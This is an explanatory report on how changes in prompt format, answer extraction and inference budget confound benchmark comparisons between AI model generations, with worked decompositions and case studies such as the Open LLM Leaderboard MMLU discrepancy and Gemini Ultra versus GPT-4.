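# Prompt format as a confound in comparing AI capabilities across model generations

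## How a change of prompt can look like progress

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. AI developers and independent testers run successive language models on the same benchmark, and the rise in scores is the usual evidence of how fast the technology is improving. That inference assumes that only the models changed. Often the newer model also received the questions in a different wording and layout, perhaps with more room to reason before answering, so some of the gain may come from the changed test conditions.

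A confound is a factor that affects the outcome and also varies with the thing being compared, so a simple before-and-after difference mixes the effects of both. Here the outcome is a score, and the comparison is between model generations, meaning successive releases in a model line or the models of successive periods. The suspected confound is the prompt, which is the text a model receives, along with the other choices a tester makes.

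### What goes into a score

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI, gives the example of a model that answers 430 of 500 benchmark questions correctly. That score describes only the model's performance on those questions, but people read it as a measure of an ability they cannot observe directly, such as reasoning or coding. Anything else that raises or lowers the score makes that reading less reliable, and the chapter lists prompt formatting as one such factor.

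Five things produce the number together: the model, the items (the questions themselves), the prompt format, the inference budget and the answer-extraction rule. The inference budget is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words), the time or the attempts a model may spend on a task. Answer extraction is the rule or program that reads the final answer out of whatever the model wrote. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, write the whole thing as a chain of nested steps, which comes to roughly this:

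score = average( mark( run( model, prompt( items ) ) ) )

Each step works on the output of the step before it, so an error in any step carries through to the final score. One cybersecurity benchmark in the audit cut off a model's output at the first line break, which is harmless if the model answers on one line. But Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning first, so the benchmark cut it off before it had answered and recorded blank answers. Letting the model finish, and removing the reasoning before scoring, raised its score by 85.9 percentage points.

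*Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) measured two of these parts in isolation, using one small model (Qwen3-8B) and 1,319 grade-school maths problems. The model scored 0.08% with a limit of 8 tokens per answer and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024. Verma then scored one fixed set of the model's answers under three extraction rules. Taking the last number in the text gave 90.37%, taking the number after a set marker gave 87.87%, and a looser search for phrases such as "answer is" gave 54.59%, because it kept picking up intermediate sums.

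Smaller errors are more worrying than a score of 0.08%, which anyone would check before publishing. At a limit of 512 tokens, 3% of the answers were still cut short and the score was about one point too low. An error of that size is easy to miss and can change the order of two closely matched models.

In this report, prompt format means everything about how a question is presented that leaves its content unchanged: wording, layout, option labels, worked examples and the requested form of answer. Elicitation is broader and means everything evaluators do to get a model to show what it can do. This includes the prompt, tools, the inference budget, the number of attempts and the scaffold, which is the program around a model that lets it act in steps and call tools.

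### One question in three formats

An easy test question is which gas makes up most of the Earth's atmosphere. The options are oxygen, nitrogen, carbon dioxide and argon. A tester could put the question to a model in any of the following ways.

| Format | What the model receives | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Options scored by probability | The question, then the word "Answer:" | The option to which the model gives the highest probability as the next words |
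| Letter requested | The question, the four gases labelled A to D, and an instruction to reply with one letter | The letter the model writes |
| Free reasoning first | The question, the labelled gases, and an instruction to think step by step and finish with a line giving the letter | The letter on the last line |

In the first format the model writes nothing at all. A language model works by assigning a probability to every possible next token, and the testing program simply looks those probabilities up. For an option made of tokens a₁, a₂ and so on, following a prompt x, it computes

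log P(option) = log P(a₁ | x) + log P(a₂ | x, a₁) + …

and picks the option with the highest total, a procedure set out in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024). Since each extra token can only lower the total, "carbon dioxide" starts at a disadvantage against "argon". Many testers therefore divide by the length of the option, which is one more choice that can change the winner. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, also describe a version in which the prompt lists the labelled options and the program compares the probabilities of the letters.

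Probability scoring suits base models, which have learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. It needs no answer extraction, and it rules out any reasoning before the answer, as *In Case You Missed It* (2024) points out. When the prompt asks for a letter instead, the model sees the alternatives and has to match the right gas to its label. If it replies "Nitrogen, of course", a strict extraction rule finds no letter and marks the answer wrong. The third format lets the model reason before answering, which matters little for the nitrogen question but a great deal for a mechanics problem. It also makes the score more dependent on the token limit and the extraction rule.

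Prompt format would not be a confound if testers used one of these formats for every model, but they do not always do so. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a multiple-choice mathematics benchmark, scores models with public weights by probability and closed models by the text they generate, because the closed models do not reveal the probabilities. The research organisation Epoch AI compared four popular libraries' code for GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, and found a different setup in each. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, one of OpenAI's libraries opens with "You are a helpful assistant" for models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 but uses no such message for reasoning models. Because the format changes along with the model generation, a difference in scores could come from either.

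Prompting and grading methods have been changing for years. RLHF Book's course lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* divides this period into a chat era, a period of broader skills, a reasoning era and the present era of agents.

### Taking a 12-point gain apart

Suppose a laboratory tested its older model with prompt A two years ago, and today tests its newer model with prompt B. The scores are 60 and 72, so the laboratory announces a gain of 12 points. Both scores are accurate. Now suppose someone goes back and fills in the two missing tests (all the numbers are invented):

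| | Prompt A | Prompt B | Gain from switching A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 60 | 70 | 10 |
| Newer model | 68 | 72 | 4 |
| Matched gain | 8 | 2 | |

The matched gain is the newer model's score minus the older model's score under the same test conditions. It is 8 under prompt A and 2 under prompt B, both smaller than the announced gain of 12. If the laboratory had used prompt B for the older model and prompt A for the newer one, it would have reported a fall from 70 to 68, and the change of prompt would have hidden the newer model's improvement.

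How much of the 12 belongs to the model? There are two ways to walk from 60 to 72. Change the model first and the prompt second, and the steps are 8 and 4. Change the prompt first and the steps are 10 and 2. Each walk adds up to 12, but the first credits the model with 8 points and the other with only 2. The natural compromise is to average them. Writing S(old, A) for the older model's score under prompt A, and so on:

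average matched gain = ½ [ S(new, A) − S(old, A) + S(new, B) − S(old, B) ] = ½ (8 + 2) = 5

average format effect = ½ [ S(old, B) − S(old, A) + S(new, B) − S(new, A) ] = ½ (10 + 4) = 7

The two parts sum to S(new, B) − S(old, A), which is 12. On this accounting, more than half of the announced progress came from the change of prompt.

The method comes from the sociologist and demographer Evelyn Kitagawa, who devised it in 1955 to explain differences between two death rates. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, show how she weighted each part by the simple average of the two groups. Kitagawa also had a version with a third part, the interaction. Starting from the older model under prompt A, this version gives 8 for the model, 10 for the prompt and −6 for the interaction, again 12 in total.

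That −6 is the format-by-generation interaction. A change of format helps one generation more than another, so the matched gain depends on the format. Here the interaction is the matched gain under B minus the matched gain under A, 2 − 8. The averages of 5 and 7 come from assigning half of it to the change of model and half to the change of format. Equal sharing is a convention, though there is a decent argument for it. Cheng, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *A new method to attribute differences in total deaths between groups*, examined older methods that share interactions unequally and found that the answer depended on which group served as the starting point. In a comparison of deaths from falls in China and the United States, the effect of age structure under one such method was about 59,000 deaths from one starting point and about 14,000 from the other. Equal sharing gives an effect of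 the same size from either starting point. The 5 is still an average over prompts A and B rather than the true gain of the newer model, and a prompt C could shift it.

Giving both models the same prompt, whether A or B, removes the format effect from the comparison but leaves the interaction between format and model. A laboratory that uses A will report 8 points of progress and one that uses B will report 2, even though both comparisons are properly controlled. Every fixed prompt gives the same answer only when the interaction is zero, as it would be if the newer model had scored 78 under B.

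Some interaction is bound to appear near the top of the scale, since a model that already scores 97 cannot gain 10 points from a better prompt. This ceiling does not explain all of the interaction in the table, because the matched gains still differ on a log-odds scale, which has no ceiling. They are 0.35 under A and 0.10 under B. Specialists in human testing study this problem as measurement invariance, which holds when test-takers of equal ability have the same distribution of scores whatever group or condition they belong to.

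The effect of format also varies by model in real data. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, Verma compared the answer letters that models wrote with the letter probabilities at the first position of the reply. The gap between the two methods was 56 points for Qwen3-14B, 12.6 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 for Mistral-7B, so no single correction would work for all three. These models come from different families, not successive generations of one, so the result does not show whether such gaps depend on a model's age.

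*AuditKIT* (2026), a paper on evaluation software, gives an example closer to the laboratory's mistake. Asked to label 100 short texts by sentiment, Llama 2 13B scored 58% and the later Llama 3.1 8B scored 93%, which looks like a huge generational advance from a smaller model. When the evaluators added a rule that extracted the label from the surrounding words, the lowest scorer became competitive and the remaining differences were not statistically significant. With only 100 texts, this is weak evidence that the models are equal, but it is enough to reject the 35-point gap as a measure of their difference in ability.

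Some comparisons are less fragile. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and sampling settings for the reasoning model gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The benchmark has so few questions that chance could explain this spread. Epoch AI has also found that most developers' own GPQA scores are close to those from its standardised runs.

### What rests on the difference

Forecasts depend directly on gains between generations. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, describes the usual method, which is to take an indicator, work out how fast it is rising, and project when it will pass some threshold. For the invented laboratory, whose models are two years apart, a straight-line forecast based on the 12-point gain puts a score of 90 three years away. A matched gain of 8 points puts it four and a half years away, and a matched gain of 2 puts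 it eighteen years away. A straight line is a crude forecast, but more sophisticated curves are fitted to the same scores.

Developers also use score differences to decide what to build. Qian and colleagues tested six small Norwegian models, identical except for their training text, under two reasonable-looking setups that differed in question format and several scoring choices. The rankings were largely reversed, with the text collection that ranked first under one setup ranking last under the other. A developer's choice of training data could therefore have depended on which setup they used.

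For safety decisions, the serious mistake is to miss a real gain. METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates dangerous capabilities in AI models, wants test scores to reflect what a model could do after plausible improvements, because users may find better prompts after release and thieves may retrain a stolen copy. A tester who gives a new model an unsuitable prompt could conclude that it is little more capable than the last one.

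Outsiders can seldom check the test conditions behind a published gain. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 reported results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric were reported without at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. When several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a paper on a shared repository of results, traces such disagreements to differences in the programs that run the tests.

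### Three views of what to hold constant

Evaluators largely agree about scoring. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, asks evaluators to use the same scoring criteria and graders throughout. It advises that how strictly to standardise the prompt should depend on the purpose of the test, and evaluators hold three different views on this question.

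- **One prompt:** every model gets the same prompt, so that only the model changes, and the invented laboratory reports a gain of 8 or of 2 depending on which prompt it picked.
- **Each model's best:** every model gets the prompt that suits it, since a poor prompt reveals little about what a model can do, and the gain is 72 minus 70, or 2.
- **Many prompts:** every model gets the same range of prompts and the evaluator reports the average and the spread, because any single prompt is partly an accident, and the gain is 70 minus 65, or 5.

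## The case for one fixed prompt for every model

An experiment isolates one cause by holding the others constant. For language models, this means giving every model the same questions in the same wording, with the same worked examples and marking rule, so that only the models differ. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) made this argument in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, when they built HELM, an evaluation project at Stanford University. They wanted to measure the language model itself, not a system built around it for one task, so they prompted every model in the same way.

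Prompting two models differently can change which one scores higher. When Google announced Gemini Ultra, it compared the model's 90.04% on MMLU with the 86.4% OpenAI had reported for GPT-4. But Gemini Ultra had used an elaborate method with step-by-step reasoning, while GPT-4 had answered directly after five worked examples. Mai and Liang point out in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) that Gemini Ultra scored 83.7% with GPT-4's method. When both models used that method, Gemini Ultra trailed by 2.7 points instead of leading by 3.6.

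A fixed protocol also lets outsiders check a result, because anyone with access to the model can rerun the same prompt. And it removes the reward for tuning prompts. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, written by the maintainers of a popular testing library, calls evaluations advertisements and describes the pressure on developers to choose flattering prompts. If an evaluator sets one prompt for everybody in advance, a developer gains nothing by searching through a hundred prompts.

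A fixed prompt is also cheaper. HELM's first round covered 30 models and took $38,001 in fees for the commercial models and about 19,500 hours of GPU time for the open ones. Searching for a good prompt for each model would have multiplied these expenses. The spending went toward wider coverage. Before HELM, the models had results on an average of 17.9% of its core tests, and some had no test in common. Afterward, the average was 96%.

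Liang and colleagues chose plain, generic prompts because they hoped to steer developers towards models that respond well to direct requests, without "model-specific incantations". On this view, a model that does badly because the prompt is ordinary has a real weakness, and its score should reflect that.

### Three programs for one benchmark

In 2023 the best-known fixed protocol was that of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Users noticed that LLaMA, Meta's model and the leader at the time, had a much lower MMLU score there than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face looked for the cause and reported in *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* that testers were using three different programs for the same benchmark. Meta had adapted the original code from MMLU's creators at Berkeley, Stanford had written its own for HELM, and the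 leaderboard used the evaluation harness of EleutherAI, a non-profit research group.

The three programs used nearly the same prompts, each with five worked examples. HELM and the harness put "Question:" before the question. The harness also put "Choices:" before the options and left out an opening line that named the subject. The programs differed more in how they obtained an answer.

| Program | What counts as the model's answer | LLaMA-65B | Falcon-40B | LLaMA-7B | Falcon-7B |
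|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | The most probable of the four letters | 63.6 | 55.8 | 35.1 | 25.4 |
| HELM | The model's most probable next token, which must be the right letter | 63.7 | 57.1 | 33.9 | 27.8 |
| Harness (January 2023) | The most probable full option, letter and text together | 48.8 | 52.7 | 34.2 | 35.0 |

If a model's most probable next word was "Zygote", HELM marked the answer wrong, while the original code ignored that word and compared only the four answer letters. These two rules gave similar scores for these models, but the harness's rule gave very different ones. Falcon-40B came third under HELM and the original code, behind two LLaMA models, but first under the harness, which also moved Falcon-7B ahead of LLaMA-7B. The harness also narrowed the gap between strong and weak models. LLaMA-65B beat LLaMA-7B by 28.5 points under the original code and by 14.6 under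 the harness.

Comparing a harness score with a score from Meta's paper was a plain mistake, and a common standard prevents it. But every row of the table uses one program for all the models, and the best model still differs from row to row. EleutherAI's contributors rewrote the harness to match the original code, and Hugging Face ran the leaderboard again. This brought agreement but didn't show that the original code was the best choice. Hugging Face considered picking whichever program gave the highest average score, but noted that looking only at the four letters rules out every other answer, which may help weak models too much.

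### What the standards fix

HELM and the harness both existed before the dispute. After it, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) at the Allen Institute for AI tried in *OLMES* to settle every detail of ten multiple-choice benchmarks and to give a reason for each decision. The table compares OLMES with the version of MMLU that Mai and Liang ran on HELM.

| | MMLU on HELM | OLMES |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | All test questions in all 57 subjects | Test questions where the answers are public, with a fixed random sample of 1,000 from most large benchmarks |
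| Worked examples | The same five per subject | Five per benchmark, chosen by hand so that the correct letters are balanced |
| Wording | One simple prompt, changed only for Claude models | "Question:" and "Answer:" around the question, with set exceptions for three benchmarks |
| Source of the answer | The letter the model writes | The most probable letter or the most probable answer text, whichever format scores higher |
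| Correction for long answers | None needed | One method set for each benchmark |

OLMES goes down to the blank space before each option letter, because many models process a letter differently when a space precedes it. Its correction for long answers shows how such choices get made. Gu and colleagues compared the plain log probability with two corrections for length, by tokens and by characters, and with a fourth score for an answer a to a question q:

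ln [ P(a | q) / P(a | "Answer:") ]

This fourth score compares the answer's probability with and without the question, which corrects for unusual wording. "Whirlpool bath" is a less likely phrase than "bathtub" whatever the question, so the plain score penalizes it even when it is right. OLMES uses this correction for three benchmarks, the character count for five and no correction for two. Across 15 models, these fixed choices typically lower scores by only a fraction of a point compared with picking the best correction for each model.

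EleutherAI's harness, by contrast, is a library that can run almost any benchmark in any way, and it standardises only the defaults. Each benchmark comes with a configuration file, so researchers can describe the whole test by citing that file and the library's version. According to *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, the maintainers choose a default by looking first for a procedure that the people who train models agree on, then for a clear official version, then for agreement among evaluators. If they find none of these, they pick one of the common versions. They put trainers first partly because trainers are the first to learn how to get good results from the newest models. That is sensible for a library, but the defaults probably suit the newest generation best as a result.

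The standards also sometimes differ from each other, for example in how they average MMLU scores. The harness's maintainers say the correct score is the average over all questions, and that averaging the 57 subject scores instead can shift the result by several points. OLMES averages the subject scores, and Gu and colleagues found that this usually makes little difference.

The oddest rule in OLMES is that a tester runs every model in two formats and counts the higher score. The letter format labels the answer options, and the completion format is scored by the probabilities of the answer texts. Gu and colleagues adopted the rule because neither format worked for every model. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the weakest eight of their 15 models were near chance in the letter format but above it in the completion format, while Llama 3 70B scored 93.7% with letters and 69.0%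 with completions. When they followed OLMo-7B-0424 through its training, it stayed at chance on MMLU in the letter format for about 400 billion tokens, although its completion score showed that it had already learned some of the answers.

A standard that allowed only one of these formats could badly misstate a gain between generations. The published ARC-Challenge scores that Gu and colleagues collected include two sets that used 25 worked examples, one set in the completion format and the other in the letter format. From Llama 2 7B to Llama 3 8B, the score rose 7.1 points in the completion format (53.1% to 60.2%) and 24.9 points in the letter format (53.7% to 78.6%). Developers reported both kinds of result as "25-shot ARC-Challenge".

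Taking the better of two formats for each model keeps the rule fixed but not the prompt, so two models in the same column of a table may have answered in different ways. The Allen Institute followed this rule for its own later model line in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025).

The rule seems less necessary for more recent models. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, tested 22 models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Mistral families without worked examples, and found that the better format depended on the benchmark. On MMLU, the models averaged 63.6% with letters and 40.1% with completions. On HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the most plausible continuation of a short scene, they averaged 34.4% with letters and 70.8% with completions. On each benchmark, nearly all the models did better with the same format. This supports the fixed-prompt view, because an evaluator can choose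 one format per benchmark and put few current models at a disadvantage. It does not help with older models that had never learned to answer by letter.

### Gains under one protocol

Hugging Face has archived its leaderboard after testing more than 11,000 models. Stanford CRFM's HELM went into maintenance mode in June 2026, according to the project's documentation, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*. Other organisations now run the newest models themselves.

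Epoch AI tests only chat versions of models. On its science and mathematics benchmarks, it asks them to reason step by step, gives no worked examples and leaves the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) empty. It runs most models 16 times on GPQA-Diamond and publishes the full transcripts. Temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is, still varies because each model runs at its developer's default. For agents, Epoch AI's staff choose the setup based on the purpose of the test. A standard scaffold is usually enough for comparing models, but finding the limit of what AI can do requires the leading commercial products.

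The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has used fixed scaffolds and a weighted limit on tokens, according to Costa. It uses item response theory to combine the results. These statistical models give the probability of a correct answer based on the test-taker's ability and the question's properties. Artificial Analysis, a commercial testing firm, reports a separate result for each level of reasoning effort a model offers.

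If most of the reported progress came from changing prompts, it should shrink sharply when every model gets the same prompt. In several cases it barely shrinks. Meta reported that Llama 3 70B scored 10.6 points higher than Llama 2 70B on MMLU, and Mai and Liang found a gain of 9.8 with one prompt for both. Across the ten OLMES benchmarks, the average rose from 69.0 for Llama 2 7B to 78.7 for Llama 3 8B. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) compares OpenAI's o3 Mini with its GPT-4o of eight months earlier. Averaged over seven benchmarks, o3 Mini scored 9.9 points higher with HELM's standard prompt, and still 7.3 points higher when each model had its best prompt of the five tested.

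Artificial Analysis (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its successor, GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort. The firm's knowledge test measures how often a model guesses instead of declining when it cannot answer a question correctly. This rate fell from 92% to 51%, with no loss of accuracy. The 41-point drop is far larger than most effects of prompt wording, though instructions may affect a model's readiness to guess more than they affect its knowledge. Models at the same effort setting can also use very different numbers of tokens. At maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used about 27,000 output tokens per task on the firm's general index, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 used 78,000 to reach the same score.

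Some well-known trends combine results from different protocols. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, shows the best models gaining 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, against 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Epoch AI itself runs only 13 of the 59 benchmarks in its *Included benchmarks*. The rest come from outside leaderboards with their own prompts and settings, so the index alone cannot show how much of the rise would remain under a single protocol.

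### The same words, a different task

A fixed prompt does not always give every model the same task, as HELM's staff found with Anthropic's models. Claude 2 accepted only prompts formatted as a conversation between a human and an assistant, so the standard prompt produced an error. Claude 3 accepted it but replied in whole sentences when the test expected one letter. Five worked examples had been enough to show earlier models the answer format, but Claude 3's training to follow instructions interfered, and Mai and Liang had to add "Answer with only a single letter." They found Claude 3 Opus 11.1 points ahead of Claude 2.1, while the gap is 8.3 points by Anthropic's own figures. The two models received different prompts on HELM too, so the 11.1-point gap does not come from a matched comparison.

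In that case, an old prompt lowered a new model's score. A newer style of prompt can lower an old model's score far more. GPT-NeoX-20B, a base model from 2022, scored 72.4% on an easier set of school science questions in the completion format and 26.5%, about chance, in the letter format. The harness's maintainers imagine that if the letter format had been the standard since 2020, researchers would have seen a model that seemed to have learned nothing, blamed its training data, and wasted a lot of time trying to fix it.

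Chat models can fail in much the same way. On GPQA-Diamond, Epoch AI gives no credit unless the model writes "Answer:" followed by a letter. Yi-34B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 each averaged 15%, below the 25% expected from random guessing. A successor that learned only to use the right format, and guessed every time, would gain 10 points.

Liang and colleagues conceded from the start that a model may do poorly under their prompts and well under others. This matters less to someone choosing a model for ordinary use, who would be right to avoid one that cannot follow a plain request. It matters much more when the score is meant to measure knowledge or reasoning, because a newer model's gain includes whatever it learned about answering in the required form.

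Reasoning models are the hardest case. *HELM Arabic* (2025), Stanford CRFM's leaderboard of Arabic benchmarks, switched off reasoning in every model that allowed it and excluded the models that did not. This keeps conditions equal in one sense, but it removes much of what sets the newer models apart. If reasoning is left on, a prompt that asks for a single letter still lets a reasoning model work through the problem at length before it answers, while an older model has to answer at once.

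## The case for each model's best prompt

A model can know an answer and still lose the mark because the prompt does not suit it, as happened to the chat models that left out the word "Answer:". Supporters of the second view regard such a result as a failure of the test. For them, a capability is what a model can do when someone asks it well, so the score to report is the highest one that any reasonable prompt brings out. Writing S(m, p) for the score of model m under prompt p:

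best score of m = maximum of S(m, p) over all allowed prompts p

For the invented laboratory, the gain is 8 points under prompt A but 2 points when each model's best score is compared. The extra 6 points measure how much worse prompt A suited the older model, a mismatch that didn't affect anyone who used that model with prompt B. People who rely on a model for their work rewrite prompts that fail, so a score from one generic prompt can understate the performance they get.

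Safety testing makes the argument more pressing, because missing a dangerous capability is worse than taking some unnecessary precautions. The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025 (CSET, Georgetown University), reflects this concern. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation and minimise under-elicitation. Elicitation must also match what likely misusers could manage. Prompt engineering is one of the listed measures, along with scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning and more computing at test time.

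### What better prompts add

Aali and colleagues measured how much HELM's standard prompt understates models' performance. They tested six models on seven benchmarks, three general and four medical, with five prompting methods. Four of the methods used DSPy, a library that builds prompts from a template and can search for better ones.

| Method | What changes | Average of six models | o3 Mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
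|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM's standard prompt | No worked examples, no request to reason | 60.5 | 70.9 | 64.8 |
| DSPy's layout | Same instruction, new layout | 61.4 | 73.2 | 65.1 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Adds a request to reason first | 66.2 | 72.7 | 69.4 |
| Searched examples | Also adds worked examples that did well on separate questions | 66.5 | 73.1 | 69.3 |
| Searched instructions and examples | Also rewrites the instruction | 66.2 | 73.1 | 69.8 |

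With each model using its best method, scores rose by about 6 points on average. OpenAI's o3 Mini gained only 2.3, probably because it is a reasoning model, which works through problems without being prompted to. The smallest model, Qwen3 4B, gained 12.6. The gap between the top two, o3 Mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, shrank from 6.1 points to 3.4.

The order of the models changed on five of the seven benchmarks, though some of these changes mean little. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, o3 Mini's lead of 0.8 points became a lead of 2.2 for Claude, but each score has a margin of error of about 3 points. The change on MedCalc-Bench, which asks for medical calculations from patient notes, is much harder to dismiss. Claude was 13 points behind with the standard prompt and 0.6 ahead when each model had its best prompt. Better prompts can also widen the gap between models. On the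 science questions of GPQA, o3 Mini's lead over Claude grew from 0.6 points to 4.3.

The comparison of Qwen3 4B with Llama 3.3 70B, an older model about 18 times its size, depends almost entirely on the prompt. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3 4B scored 20 points lower than Llama 3.3 70B with HELM's prompt (44.9% against 64.7%), but the two were about even with the best prompts (68.6% against 68.5%).

These results are good evidence against HELM's particular prompt but weaker evidence that each model needs its own, because nearly all of the improvement came from asking the models to reason. If every model gets the same step-by-step prompt, o3 Mini leads Claude by 3.3 points, almost exactly the gap between their best scores. A supporter of fixed prompts could accept everything in the table and switch to a better fixed prompt.

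Cost is not much of an obstacle, since the most expensive prompt search in the study cost less than $10. However, the two search methods produced long prompts, which added more than 1,700 tokens to every question, compared with 164 for the step-by-step prompt.

### How far the best prompt differs between models

Some choices of format suit nearly all models. Lee and colleagues' 22 models did better with letters on MMLU and with completions on HellaSwag, and six other benchmarks showed the same kind of split. On ARC-Challenge, the models averaged 77.8% with letters and 41.5% with completions, while on PIQA, a test of everyday physical sense, they averaged 60.3% with letters and 78.0% with completions. A question that begins "Which of the following" makes little sense unless the model can see the options, whereas a half-finished sentence is close to what language models learn from in training.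 Up to ten worked examples narrowed these gaps but usually did not close them.

The choice between letters and completions therefore depends mostly on the task, while the choice of wording varies more from model to model. In the master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) trained two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 0.6B, on dozens of datasets with several prompt templates each. The best template was the same for both models on only about 30% of the datasets, and the worst template was the same on about 43%. With an average of 6.3 templates per dataset, chance would produce a match on roughly one dataset in six, so the models did share some preferences. Two models of this size are also weak evidence about the large ones that set records.

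*Mind Your Format* (2024), an older study, reached a similar result with more models. It compared the ten best of 30 templates for each of 19 base models, and only a few pairs of models shared seven or more. The best templates often differed even between models from the same family, and a template that worked well for one model could be among the worst for another.

A prompt chosen using one model can still work well on another. *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels* (2022) used one model to choose a template and then tested it on another. In 63 of the 64 pairings, the chosen template did at least as well on average as a typical one. But a prompt can be above average for every model without being the best for any of them. An evaluator who only wants to avoid bad prompts can therefore probably use the same one for every model, but finding each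 model's best prompt takes a separate search.

A single model may not have one best prompt. Sadrieh compared the effect of templates on whole datasets with their effect on individual questions. On average, 54% of the variation on individual questions came from templates helping with some questions and hurting on others, which no fixed ranking can capture. The share was over 70% on some datasets and 15% on HellaSwag, where a few templates were bad for almost every question.

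### The winning score is partly luck

Suppose a tester tries 20 prompts that are all equally good, so that the model's true accuracy is 60% with each of them. On a test of 100 questions, chance alone scatters the scores around 60 with a standard deviation of

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = 0.049, or 4.9 points

The highest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the middle. The tester can therefore expect a winning score of about 60 + 1.87 × 4.9, or 69, even though no prompt is better than any other. The bias grows with the number of prompts and shrinks with the number of questions:

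| Prompts tried | Expected excess with 100 questions | Expected excess with 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.7 points | 1.8 points |
| 20 | 9.1 points | 2.9 points |
| 100 | 12.3 points | 3.9 points |

These figures are upper estimates, because all the prompts run on the same questions and their scores tend to rise and fall together. If the correlation between scores is r, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − r), so a correlation of 0.7 reduces the 9 points to about 5. If the tester tries 20 prompts on the new model and one on the old, that is still enough to look like a generation of progress.

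Testers can fix this by choosing the prompt on some questions and reporting its score on others. In the example, the tester could pick the prompt that scores best on 50 questions and run it on the other 50, where its expected score is 60. Scoring it on only 50 questions raises the standard deviation from 4.9 points to 6.9. Testers can recover some of the lost precision by repeating the procedure with many random splits and averaging the results.

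*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, using eleven models with public weights and two automatic search methods. When scored on the questions used to select them, the winning prompts averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above the paper's reference value. Part of this gap is the real advantage of a good prompt over a typical one, because the reference gives nearly equal weight to every prompt on the shortlist (one that scores 10 points higher gets only about 11% more weight). The paper's data allow a cleaner comparison, with winners picked on one half of the questions and scored on the other half, over ten random splits. These held-out scores were on average 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than the winners' original scores.

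A bias of less than a point matters mainly in close comparisons. For example, GLM-4 scored 25.5% on the mathematics questions with its default prompt. The prompt chosen by one of the searches appeared to do better, scoring 25.7% on the questions used to select it, but it scored 24.8% on held-out questions.

Aali and colleagues kept the test questions out of their prompt searches, but then picked the best of the five methods for each model by its test score. This had little effect on the average gain over HELM's prompt, which is 5.7 points with the step-by-step prompt for every model and 6.1 with the best method for each.

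Searching for a prompt without using the test answers may also produce a worse prompt than searching with them. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021) reported that prompts chosen without the test answers typically scored several points below the best available prompt and did not consistently beat the average one. The paper predates chat models, but the same caution applies to any published maximum that relied on the test answers, because a user with a new problem has no such answers to choose a prompt with.

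Choosing a separate prompt for every question is much riskier. If the tester credits the model whenever any of ten prompts succeeds, a model that guesses at random among four options will score about 94%, because its chance of being right at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.75¹⁰.

This is a reason for caution about another result from Lee and colleagues. They trained a small classifier to choose between the letter and completion formats for each question, and reported average gains of 5.7 points on HellaSwag and 7.4 on PIQA over the better single format. But the classifier's input includes the question, the options and the index of the answer, so it may have learned which format would lead to the right choice. On WinoGrande, where each question has two options, the classifier raised Qwen3 0.6B's accuracy from 53% to 81%. A model close to guessing in both formats is unlikely to have known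 that many of the answers.

### Gemini Ultra against GPT-4

The best-known case of a custom prompting method is Google's December 2023 comparison of Gemini Ultra with GPT-4. Gemini Ultra scored higher in that comparison, but GPT-4 scored higher when both models had the same five examples. In *Introducing Gemini*, Pichai and Hassabis (2023) called Gemini Ultra the first model to outperform human experts on MMLU and credited a "new benchmark approach" that let the model think more carefully about difficult questions.

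The approach had several steps. Gemini Ultra wrote 32 separate chains of reasoning for a question. If enough of them agreed, their shared answer counted. If not, the program discarded them all and used the answer the model gave without reasoning. Google set the required level of agreement for each model on separate validation questions, which is the held-out remedy described above. Google's technical report, *Gemini* (2023), gives enough figures to compare the two models in several ways:

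| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Gemini Ultra's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
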